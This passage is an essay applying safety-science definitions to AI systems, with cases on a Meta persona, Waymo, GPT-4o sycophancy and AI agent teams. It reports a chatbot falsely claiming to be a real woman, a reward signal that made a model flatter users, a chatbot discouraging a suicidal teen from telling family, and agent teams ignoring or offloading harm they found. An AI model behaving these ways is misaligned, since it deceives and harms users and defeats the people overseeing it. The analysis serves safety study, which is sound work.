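# Preventing failures or bounding losses: what safety science means by a safe AI system

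## What safety science means by loss, hazard, failure and risk

Safety science is the study of how accidents happen in engineered and organised systems and how people can prevent them. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and missile building shaped much of it during the twentieth century, but they didn't agree on what "safe" means. Some call a system safe when identifiable failures don't happen, others when it can succeed as conditions change, and others when losses stay within acceptable bounds. The choice of definition can matter a great deal for AI products, though it seldom matters much for a steam boiler.

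Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef who had never regained his mental focus after a stroke, died in New Jersey in March 2025. He had packed a bag to visit Big sis Billie, a Meta chatbot persona that he had met on Facebook Messenger and taken for a real woman. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reconstructs the exchange from transcripts that his family shared with Reuters. The chatbot's messages were flirtatious, repeatedly assured him that "she" was real, proposed a meeting and gave a street address with a door code. He fell near a car park while hurrying to the train after dark, and spent three days on life support before he died.

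It is hard to find a broken part, because as far as the reporting shows, every part worked within the rules Meta had written for it. Messenger delivered the messages and displayed a notice that they were AI-generated and that some might be inaccurate, although the chatbot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. Meta's internal standards for chatbot behaviour ran to more than 200 pages, and Horwitz found no restriction in them on bots claiming to be real people or proposing real-life meetings. Meta may still not have wanted this conversation. According to BHRRC's *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports*, the standards cover what is acceptable and not necessarily what is "ideal or even preferable".

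To decide whether the system was unsafe, we need a definition of safety. The available definitions depend on a few words that engineers use more narrowly than other people do.

### Aircraft, reactors and missiles

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, tells much of the field's history in *Safety III* (2020). She wrote the paper to rebut a rival theorist, Erik Hollnagel, so she is not a neutral source, but she takes the missile history from Air Force and other engineering sources.

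Early aviation relied on a method called fly-fix-fly. After a crash, investigators found the cause, engineers removed it, and the lesson eventually went into standards and regulations. This worked well for preventing repeats of an accident but could not prevent the first one. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, in which 8,547 people died, and investigators mostly blamed the pilots.

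Intercontinental missiles had no pilots, so their accidents could not be blamed on pilot error. The Air Force was in a hurry to deploy them, so it built the missiles and their silos while it was still testing the design and training the crews. Each designer and manager was responsible for the safety of their own part, and many problems where parts met went unnoticed. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. The necessary modifications would have cost so much that the United States retired the whole weapon system after less than two of its planned ten years. Investigators traced the failed launches to causes that included inadequate requirements, construction errors, and managers who went ahead despite warnings because of the schedule.

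Fly-fix-fly requires at least one accident for each lesson, and the Department of Defense would not accept that with nuclear weapons. Its engineers developed System Safety, a discipline in which engineers look for dangerous states of the whole system during design. In 1966 the department required it on all development and modification contracts. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E* lists the resulting standard, MIL-STD-882, as still active.

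Other industries developed their own approaches to safety, and the definitions people now apply to AI still reflect them. Nuclear engineers could not wait for enough accidents to estimate how often they happen, so they modelled the sequences of events that might release radiation and calculated probabilities from the reliability of each barrier. Chemical companies, under pressure from insurers, spoke of "loss prevention" and concentrated on keeping explosive and toxic material contained. Aircraft designers assumed that failed components cause accidents, and they built in backups, because an aircraft in flight often has no safe state to fall back on.

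### Systems, losses and hazards

We have to define what belongs to a system before we can say what it did wrong. Leveson points out in *Safety-III*, a later paper on healthcare, that the physical aircraft is a small part of the air transportation system, and that many of the most effective safety improvements came in the system's social and organisational parts. A deployed AI system similarly includes a trained model and the software, users, operators and organisations through which it acts. For Big sis Billie, that includes the persona, the Messenger window, the blue check mark beside the profile picture, Meta's content standards and the man typing.

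A textbook chapter on machine learning, *Safety*, goes as far as to hold that neither software nor a trained model can be unsafe by itself. Harm needs a route into the world, such as a controller that accelerates a car or a physician who follows a bad recommendation. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the thought to the most capable models: whatever researchers learn about a model's inner workings, hazards can still arise from events in the system around it. (STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is Leveson's technique for finding hazards.)

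A *loss* is an outcome that the people with a stake in a system want to avoid, such as the chemical poisoning of a plant's neighbours or Wongbandue's death. Engineers also count the wreck of a spacecraft with nobody aboard, and *Safety* includes stress, financial loss and political polarisation. Stakeholders decide what counts as a loss, so two groups looking at the same system can start from different lists.

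A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss when conditions around it are unfavourable. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) takes the usual, stricter wording from the STPA handbook, which says that a hazard will lead to a loss when it coincides with particular "worst-case environmental conditions". Engineers distinguish hazards from losses because they can control only the hazards. In Leveson's example of a chemical plant, a gas can poison someone only if it escapes, the weather carries it towards people instead of dispersing it, and the people are in its path. The plant's designer can control only the escape, so the escape is the hazard, even if the gas drifts away without harming anyone.

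In the New Jersey case, the hazard was a confused man's belief that a woman was waiting for him at a real address. Combined with darkness, haste and a fall, that belief led to his death, though it might have led only to a wasted train journey.

With driverless taxis, an obvious hazard has occurred without leading to the worst loss. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also request a confirmation check before it proceeds. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and the slow responses added to congestion on already jammed streets. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025)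 reported that the taxis froze and caused traffic jams.

A taxi stopped in a junction does not in itself harm anyone. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the worse case of hundreds of frozen robotaxis blocking the way during an earthquake, flood or fire. If they block an ambulance, the hazard becomes a loss. A commuter might already count the traffic jam as a loss, and the definition allows that.

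### Failure and reliability

A *component failure* occurs when a part of the system (hardware, software, a person or a procedure) does not do what its specification requires. Leveson prefers "specified" to "intended" because designers cannot build to an intention that people state only after an accident. A brake line fails when it leaks, and a traffic-sign detector fails when a few stickers on a stop sign cause it to classify the sign as a speed-limit sign.

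The sign detector is an easy case because everyone knows the right answer. *Safety* warns that trained models generally have no meaningful functional specification, and that developers may be unable to say what a correct output would be. Wongbandue's first message to Big sis Billie was the letter "T". No document specifies the correct reply, so it is unclear what would count as a failure.

*Reliability* is the probability that a part or system does what its specification requires, whether or not that is safe. Engineers often express it as the average time between failures. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) mentions an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, so a reliability figure can be badly wrong even for hardware.

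With trained models, developers usually measure accuracy, the share of right answers on test data, and robustness, which means that small changes to the input leave the output alone. In symbols, a model *f* is robust around an input *x* if, for every other input *x′*,

d(*x*, *x′*) < ε ⇒ *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x′*)

where d measures how far apart two inputs are and ε is the largest difference that counts as small. A stop sign in fog should still come out as a stop sign. The formula has no term for the speed of the car or for a person crossing the road, and *Safety* accordingly treats robustness as a matter of reliability.

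### The gun in the desert and the gun in the mall

Reliability and safety are different properties, though people often treat them as one. Leveson grants that treating them as one was a reasonable shortcut when most accidents began with a failed component. To separate the two, she imagines someone in an empty desert who points a gun away from themselves and pulls the trigger. The gun fires, and the act is both reliable and safe. If the same person does this in a crowded mall, the gun is just as likely to fire, but the act is no longer safe.

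Reliability is judged under environmental conditions specified in advance, while safety depends on the conditions a system actually encounters. Leveson concludes that only safety depends on context, which is slightly too strong because her own definition of failure refers to performance under specified environmental conditions.

Waymo's confirmation check is the AI counterpart. Waymo introduced it as a precaution in its early deployment, and the company says it worked during smaller outages. When nearly a third of the city lost power, the check helped to block the streets. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar, older case from Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, which disabled the cars as designed. The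 ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) extends the point to AI in general, saying that each AI in a system may be "operating exactly as it was trained and still lead to hazards".

A system can also be safe even if its parts are unreliable. *Safety* gives Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it is less likely to burst. But if a thick-walled tank bursts, it may do so at a higher pressure and explode more violently. A thinner, less reliable tank can be safer if it has a valve that lets gas out in time.

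By the same logic, the chapter advises machine learning developers to assume that the model will make mistakes and to add safeguards that keep those mistakes from causing accidents. One of its examples of a hazard is a pavement delivery robot going too fast while not recognising pedestrians. The hazard requires both conditions, so if a separate controller holds the robot to a speed at which it cannot hurt anyone, the robot can be safe even with a mediocre pedestrian detector.

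### Exposure and risk

*Exposure* is the amount of use a system gets, in flights, miles, conversations or decisions. Total harm is the rate of harm multiplied by exposure. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 as 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident. Waymo reports that its driverless cars have travelled more than 100 million miles. Chatbots can build up exposure faster than any vehicle, and a harm that occurs once in ten million conversations would occur about a hundred times in a billion.

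Exposure to a rare condition can also rise suddenly. Waymo doesn't say how often its cars send confirmation requests, but suppose they send one for every hundred dark traffic signals. The staff who answer would then rarely get a request because of a single broken light, but would get about 70 in a day if 7,000 signals were dark.

*Risk*, as most engineers use the word, combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is. The simplest version multiplies the two:

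risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

This puts rare, catastrophic events such as reactor meltdowns on the same scale as common, moderate ones such as car crashes. It also allows comparisons between machines and people. *Safety* suggests that a delivery robot might count as safe enough if its accidents are rare and much less frequent than those of human operators. In practice, many engineers skip the arithmetic and sort hazards into rough classes such as "unlikely" and "very severe".

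Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, defines risk by how well a system's controls can enforce its safety constraints, rather than by probability. Two engineers who use different definitions of risk can therefore disagree about a system's risk even if they agree on every fact about the system.

### Competing definitions of safety

Hollnagel named two definitions of safety. *Safety-I* means that "as few things as possible go wrong", which people achieve by finding and fixing failures. *Safety-II* means that "as many things as possible go right", which he understands as an ability to succeed under varying conditions. Leveson answered with *Safety-III*, "freedom from unacceptable losses as identified by the system stakeholders", which engineers achieve by controlling hazards across the whole system. The *acceptable-risk account* is older than these labels and has no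 single author. In the National Academies' version, adapted from an international guide for standards writers, a system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates.

Safety-III and the acceptable-risk account both judge a system by its losses rather than its failures, so they can be called "loss-bounding accounts". Safety-III sets constraints against specific losses, such as requiring that aircraft keep a minimum distance apart or that a plant never release toxic gas, while the acceptable-risk account sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum number of fatalities per million flights.

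For a companion chatbot, a constraint might be that it never tells a user it is human. A numerical limit might be a maximum number of serious injuries per billion conversations. The chatbot could claim to be human every day and stay under the limit if few people came to harm by believing it. It could also exceed the limit without ever making that claim, by causing a kind of harm that nobody had thought to list.

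## What makes an AI system's failures diffuse

A limit on serious injuries per billion conversations is useful only if somebody can count the injuries and connect them to the chatbot, which is hard when failures are diffuse. A failure is *diffuse* if nobody can trace the harm to one broken part, or if the harm affects many people slightly, builds up over time, or falls outside everyone's duties. These four conditions call for different remedies, and a failure can meet only one of them.

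### Cause, victims, time and responsibility

A failure is *diffuse in cause* when no correction to a single part would have prevented the harm. Investigators can test for this by asking, for each part, whether the harm would still have happened if only that part had been corrected. Corrections have to include redesigns, because a part can cause harm while doing exactly what a bad specification requires. Switching off the whole product doesn't count as correcting a part, because if it did, no failure would be diffuse.

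By this test, an accident can have a fairly local cause even when no component fails. No taxi malfunctioned in the San Francisco gridlock, but a different rule for confirmation checks would probably have kept most of them moving. The cause of Wongbandue's death also looks less diffuse than it did at first, since enforcing one rule against personas claiming to be human might well have prevented it.

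When several causes add up, a failure is diffuse in cause only if no single repair fixes it. Suppose that flattery does damage above 10 on some scale, and that three changes to a model each add 4, for a total of 12. Removing any one of them brings the total down to 8, which is enough to fix the failure, so it is not diffuse in cause. With five such changes, the total is 20 and removing one still leaves 16, so the failure is diffuse in cause.

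A failure is *diffuse in victims* when it harms many people and even the worst-affected lose too little to complain about, but their combined losses are large. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) measured a harm of this kind from sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. In one of its experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot to be either sycophantic or not. People who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

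People don't file complaints about becoming a tenth less willing to apologise. The total loss across hundreds of millions of users could still be large, although the experiment measured what people intended just after the chat, not what they later did.

Harm is *diffuse in time* when it accumulates over many interactions. A reviewer can test for this by checking whether the whole history looks objectionable even though no single exchange does when read alone. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a case that comes close. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. The harm built up over weeks and had one direct victim. It does not fully pass the test,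 because the chatbot's last messages included practical instructions that any reviewer would have objected to on their own. But OpenAI later acknowledged that its guardrails could degrade in long conversations, a fault that reviewers cannot find by checking messages one at a time.

Finally, a failure is *diffuse in responsibility* when no one person or firm had the duty to stop it. The test is whether we can name a person or firm that, before the harm happened, had both the duty and the power to prevent it. Kolt, a legal scholar, argues that organisations building AI systems have little incentive to install safeguards because they do not bear the costs of "diffuse societal harms". Who pays for a harm is a slightly different question from who had the duty to prevent it, since a firm can have a clear duty and still pay nothing if none of its victims has lost enough to sue.

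### Rare, random and catastrophic failures

A diffuse failure can be very common, although people sometimes use "diffuse" to mean rare, random or enormous. A failure is rare if it has a low rate per unit of exposure. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers judge whether the poster behaved badly. Readers had judged against the poster in every case, but the average model told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of them. Reddit users are no moral authority, but the average model contradicted them too often for the disagreement to be called rare.

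A random failure is one that nobody can predict case by case, such as a light bulb burning out. It usually comes from one broken part and is easy to diagnose afterwards.

A catastrophic failure can also be diffuse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions wear down economies, political institutions and public trust until a modest shock causes a collapse that people cannot reverse. The accumulative kind would be diffuse in time. Kolt holds that AI "black swans", Nassim Taleb's name for unexpected events of extreme impact, would arise from interactions within complex social and technical systems rather than from one piece of technology. If so, these rare catastrophes would probably be diffuse in cause.

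### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The account comes from the company at fault, but it's unusually specific.

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o by training it on examples of good responses and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves.

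The April update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

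Almost every check before launch came out well. Offline evaluations, which engineers run on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users, the small group that tried the new model seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, add that these users were more likely to come back to it daily. The exception was a hands-on check by experienced staff, some of whom said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI chose to go with its metrics over its testers' impressions.

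OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began fully rolling back to an earlier version, which took about a day.

User ratings were a misleading check on sycophancy. Participants in both experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. OpenAI had used people's approval both to train the model and to test it. A model whose fault is winning too much approval will easily pass that kind of test, and adding more testers of the same kind would not have helped.

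The update's harm was clearly diffuse across its victims. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the harm to most of them was probably some bad encouragement. Some people suffered far more from ChatGPT that year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with it, including three deaths, but those cases cover a much longer period than the few days this update was live.

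The sycophancy was only partly diffuse in time. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Yet users spotted the problem within a day or two, often from a single reply. When somebody mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

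Responsibility lay entirely with one company. OpenAI trained the model, heard a warning from its own staff, decided to launch, and later accepted that the decision was wrong. Its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had made that work part of the launch process, and OpenAI clearly had the duty to close that gap.

The cause of the sycophancy is harder to establish. OpenAI attributes it to the combined effect of several changes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams inside the company traced it to one cause, which was giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. We can't tell from the rollback which account is right, because it removed all the changes at once. It also restored a March version that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had included among those he called too sycophantic. So some of the sycophancy predated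 April, and correcting the April changes could have reduced it without eliminating it.

### Teams of AI agents

Responsibility can be diffuse among AI agents as well as among people. Developers increasingly give a task to a team of agents instead of a single agent, where each agent is a language model with its own role and tools. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on tasks where safety conflicts with a business goal.

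In one task the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They got 400 synthetic patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the program on 100 others, 28 of which were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and the instructions described a missed case as fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals on the test records, because catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 patients, and even if the program discharges the other 73, the average cost is $1,445.

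In one arrangement, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project-manager agent split the work into eight modules and gave each to a coding agent, and the coding agents could not message one another. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. They also ran a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to balance attracting views against spreading misinformation.

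The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's average safety score was than the single agent's. In one task, the safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and in the other it is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation, so the columns can't be compared.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
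| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, an idea from psychologists' studies of why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. They had another model read every agent's transcript and record, with verbatim quotations as evidence, whether anyone had run the finished program on real data, whether anyone had noticed that it was harming patients and, if so, whether anyone had tried to fix it. Teams tested less often than single agents and discovered less harm. When they did discover harm, they were less likely to try to fix it and more likely to ignore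 it, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

The researchers then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours could account for. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on the sepsis task. Among runs that were alike in testing, discovery and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points, so the three behaviours account for 84% of the original gap. On the recommender they account for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. The 84% is not a proven causal share, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but could only observe the behaviours. The annotating model also had each run's result in advance, which might have biased its annotations despite the rule about quotations.

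Several remedies, including peer review, review with an explicit safety focus and a group chat, did not work reliably. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't close the gap either. On the sepsis task, teams improved most when one coder was the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. With both in place, teams scored about as well as single agents given extra safety instructions. On the recommender task, the combination came within a few points of the single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, where an 8-point gap remained. The specification apparently made agents more cautious in their own modules but no more likely to test the whole program.

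Opus 4.1 gave a similar result on a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals for clients ranging from a car plant to a firm evading sanctions. An independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above a single consultant's.

These results come from simulations with one company's models, and the benchmark is debatable, because a lower safety score partly reflects a different choice between two goals that nobody could meet at once. Still, the sepsis task separates the kinds of diffuseness well. No agent was clearly responsible for the whole program's safety, but the victims were not diffuse, since each missed case stood for a death. Adding one role repaired most of the damage for most of the models. In a real hospital, the people who deployed such a team would presumably still have a duty to test it.

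### Whether the worst failures still show up in one output

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (July 2026), Kasneci and Kasneci argue that quiet, distributed failures now matter most. They think people who evaluate and govern AI still assume that safety failures are mostly local, confined to an output and immediately recognizable, when "increasingly, they are none of those things".

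The neglected failures are said to have four features: they look like ordinary operation, arise across several components and institutions, build up over time, and weaken the people and procedures that would have caught them. Only the last is really new. Users of an assistant that is right nearly every time learn to stop checking it, and their over-reliance can grow unnoticed until a serious error gets through. Similarly, an organisation may keep a human reviewer who signs off every decision but has neither the time nor the authority to reject one.

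The GPT-4o update strongly supports this part of the argument. OpenAI relied on users' approval to catch bad behaviour, and sycophancy raised that approval. The agent teams support it too, since a reviewer who approved each module separately could miss that the assembled program was discharging people with sepsis.

The claim that the *most serious* failures are no longer visible in a single output is much weaker. Wongbandue's chatbot gave him a street address, and Raine's gave him instructions. The sepsis program's mistakes would have been obvious to anyone who ran it on the training records, but often nobody did. These failures were visible enough, but nobody with the authority to act was looking. This is a problem of duty and attention, and it would help to make a named person responsible for the whole system, as Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend.

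Known cases, however, are a biased sample. Journalists and lawyers find the deaths that come with a damning transcript. Researchers' definitions can also bias the sample. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed 874 reports from a public database of AI incidents, defining an AI failure as behaviour by an AI component that results in "immediate technical harms". That definition is reasonable for a study of how developers work, but a count based on it leaves out any harm that takes a year to build up. Kasneci and Kasneci say that they offer a perspective, not an estimate of prevalence. It seems safe to conclude that checking outputs one at a time misses some serious failures, but nobody has the data to tell whether it now misses most of them, partly because small harms are hard to detect statistically.

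### Diffuse or not yet diagnosed

A sceptic could argue that a failure looks diffuse only because investigators have not yet found its cause, and there is good evidence for this. In August 2025 users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The complaints were inconsistent. Some people had serious trouble while others noticed nothing, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the trouble to three separate bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler fault sometimes excluded the most probable next word from consideration.

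The routing bug affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Anthropic's coding tool in that period had at least one message misrouted. The harm was spread across many users and had looked random to the engineers, but each bug had its own fix.

Training can also produce diffuse failures. From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors, which was harmless in any one answer and noticeable only across many. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words, and found that the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the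 datasets.

By then the habit had spread to samples without the Nerdy personality, probably because developers reused some of the model's own outputs as training data. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality but still tended to mention goblins, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI had to filter the training data as well as remove the reward signal, since a local cause can become diffuse if people find it late.

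A clue like the 66.7% helps investigators decide where to look, but they need an experiment to settle whether the failure has a local cause. They have to change one part, keep the others as they were, and see whether the harm goes away. If it does, the failure had a local cause that nobody had diagnosed. To show that a failure is diffuse in cause, they have to do this for every plausible part and find that the harm persists each time. A long search that finds no local cause isn't enough, because the investigators may have overlooked one.

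For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measure how sycophantic each version was. If the version without the thumbs-up signal behaved acceptably, the employees who blamed user feedback would be right. If every version still flattered people too much, the failure would be diffuse in cause, at least among the changes the company knew about. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries report such an experiment.

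Srinivasan and colleagues have run part of the experiment on the news recommender, trying the safety lead, the written specification and the group chat separately. On average, none of them recovered half of the gap between teams and single agents. The failure may have no single repair, or the researchers may not have tried the right one yet.

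## Safety as preventing identifiable failures

In much safety work, people look for the cause of a fault so they can fix it. Hollnagel named this approach Safety-I to argue against relying on it alone. Much of what AI companies do about safety follows the same pattern, as when engineers retrain a model with one change left out to see whether a fault goes away.

### The argument for finding and fixing

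Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, describe Safety-I as a view that industry developed between about 1965 and 1985 and that healthcare later copied too uncritically. Its users rarely state their assumptions, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People can take a system apart and understand it through its parts, which include staff and procedures as well as equipment.
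2. Each part either works or fails. Hollnagel and colleagues call this "bimodal" functioning.
3. Harm happens because something went wrong, and investigators can trace it back to a cause. Hollnagel and colleagues call this belief the "causality credo".
4. People therefore make a system safer by removing causes, or by putting barriers between the causes and the harm.

The resulting method is "find and fix". People use it after accidents and on risks spotted in advance, and they take fewer bad outcomes as proof that it worked.

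Hollnagel and colleagues think the argument fails for hospitals. Doctors and nurses constantly adjust their work to current conditions, and the same adjustments that usually lead to good outcomes occasionally lead to bad ones, so there may be no broken part to find. They also object that Safety-I measures success by counting accidents. A perfectly safe hospital would have none to count, so its managers would struggle to show that their safety budget had achieved anything. When harm is diffuse, few people report it, so a low count is even less informative.

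Hollnagel and colleagues still see a place for Safety-I. They concede that people can use it to handle many adverse events, and that analysing things by taking them apart has had some success with technology such as medical devices. That success may not extend to trained models, because nobody assembles them from parts.

### How well a trained model fits the argument

A chatbot product can easily be divided into a model, a filter that reads the model's answers, a search tool and a chat window. The model itself can't easily be divided, because it consists of billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and nobody wrote a specification for any group of them. If the model flatters people, an engineer can't remove the part responsible the way they can replace the filter.

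Even when a system can be divided into parts, studying the parts separately may not be enough. Leveson says it is enough only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops between them, and if their interactions can be examined two at a time. She thinks complex systems today usually violate these conditions. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 seems to have violated at least one, since each change looked good when engineers tested it alone.

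Dividing behavior into working and failing is also awkward, because an answer can be slightly too flattering, and the same prompt can get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Developers can still decide what counts as a failure, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives a good reason to define failure rather than success, which is that people agree on it more easily. People may disagree about whether a new aircraft is a success if its designers gave up some range to carry a bigger load, but they agree that it failed if it crashes. A chatbot developer can likewise test whether a persona ever claims to be human without first defining a good conversation, though any cutoff for excessive flattery would be somewhat arbitrary.

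The assumption that failures have findable causes holds up better than the others. Anthropic's engineers found the three bugs behind Claude's bad answers in 2025, and OpenAI found the reward that encouraged its models to mention goblins. The cause need not be a broken part. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, imagine a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing, although no component seems to have failed. The company could still prevent a repeat by removing old procedures from the collection the assistant searches.

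### Failure modes, fault trees and Swiss cheese

*Failure modes and effects analysis*, or FMEA, works forwards from parts to consequences. The analyst lists the parts of a system and the ways each part can fail. For each of these failure modes, the analyst records the effects on the rest of the system, the likely causes and how somebody would notice the failure, and then chooses controls, starting with the failures that have the worst effects. Pan and colleagues have drawn up an FMEA for AI systems, and the table shows four of its rows in simplified form.

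| Failure mode | Typical causes | How somebody would notice | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world drifts away from the training data | New users, policies or documents | More errors on a fixed set of test cases | Monitoring and retesting |
| A tool fails | Time-outs, a changed interface | A jump in tool errors | Automatic cut-offs |
| An agent takes an unsafe action | Too many permissions, a mistaken target | An attempt to delete something | Human confirmation, a way to undo the action |
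| Information gets lost between agents | Repeated summarising | Critical facts missing after a handoff | Fewer handoffs, passing on the source text |

The table is useful because each row lists what to watch and what to do. But an FMEA examines one failure at a time and does not show how failures combine. Pan and colleagues also include a row for conformity and deadlock among agents, with social influence as one of the causes. The method fits this failure less well because no single agent contains the fault.

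A *fault tree* works backwards from one unwanted event. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the technique for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and NASA later updated it for aerospace. The analyst defines the unwanted event precisely and identifies its immediate causes, then the immediate causes of those, going one step at a time so as not to skip any. The analyst joins causes with an AND gate if all of them must happen to produce the event above, and with an OR gate if any one is enough. The analysis stops when more detail would add no useful data.

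Here is a small tree for a chatbot with one filter:

- A dangerous answer reaches the user (AND)
  - The model writes the answer
  - The filter lets it through (OR)
    - The filter misjudges the answer
    - The filter has crashed and the product is running without it

The analyst then looks for *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic events that bring about the event at the top. This tree has two. In both, the model writes the answer, but the filter misclassifies it in one and is down in the other. Each set contains two events, so on this tree no single failure can hurt anyone. A cut set with only one event would be a single point of failure, and engineers would normally deal with it first.

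NASA warns that a fault tree covers only one unwanted event, and only the causes that the analyst considers realistic. The tree above has no branch for a user who becomes dependent on the chatbot over several months, because that can happen without the chatbot ever giving a dangerous answer.

The psychologist James Reason developed the *Swiss cheese model*, a qualitative picture of how protections fail. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. Harm gets through only when holes in every slice line up. Some holes are active failures, such as a nurse giving the wrong drug. Others are latent conditions, which can go unnoticed for years, such as two drugs in similar packaging.

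The model is popular in AI policy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent, overlapping layers of defence and compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that developers need layers because no single technique guarantees enough safety. It gives an example in which the chance of every safeguard failing together is one in ten billion, if the safeguards fail independently.

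### When safeguards fail together

Suppose that the model and the filter each fail on one dangerous request in 1,000. If they fail independently, they fail together on

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

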